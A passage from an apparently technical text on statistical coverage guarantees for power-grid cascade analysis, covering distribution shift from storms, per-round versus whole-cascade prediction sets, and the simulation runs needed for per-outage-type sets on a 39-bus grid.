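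If a storm then raises the share of double outages from 2% to 50%, coverage falls to about 48%. In general, if the new conditions change the probability of any event by at most δ, coverage falls by at most δ. An analyst who expects a shift of up to 0.04 can therefore aim for 99% to be sure of 95%. With a shift of 0.48, as in this storm, the analyst can guarantee at most 52%, however many runs they sample.

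A cascade produces such shifts by itself, since the states in its third round may look nothing like the sampled ones. Sampling whole cascades and giving each one a single score avoids this problem if the real cascade starts under conditions like those of the sampled ones. Computing a separate 95% set for each round gives a weaker guarantee, only 75% after five rounds, because the chances of error add up.

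The analyst could also compute a separate set for each type of outage. A set with 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 runs, so the 39-bus grid's 1,035 double outages would need about a million runs, and its 15,180 triple outages about 15 million. There are far too few recorded blackouts, so the runs would have to come from a simulator. The stated probability would then apply to the simulated grid, and errors in the plant model would affect it just as they affect a proved envelope.
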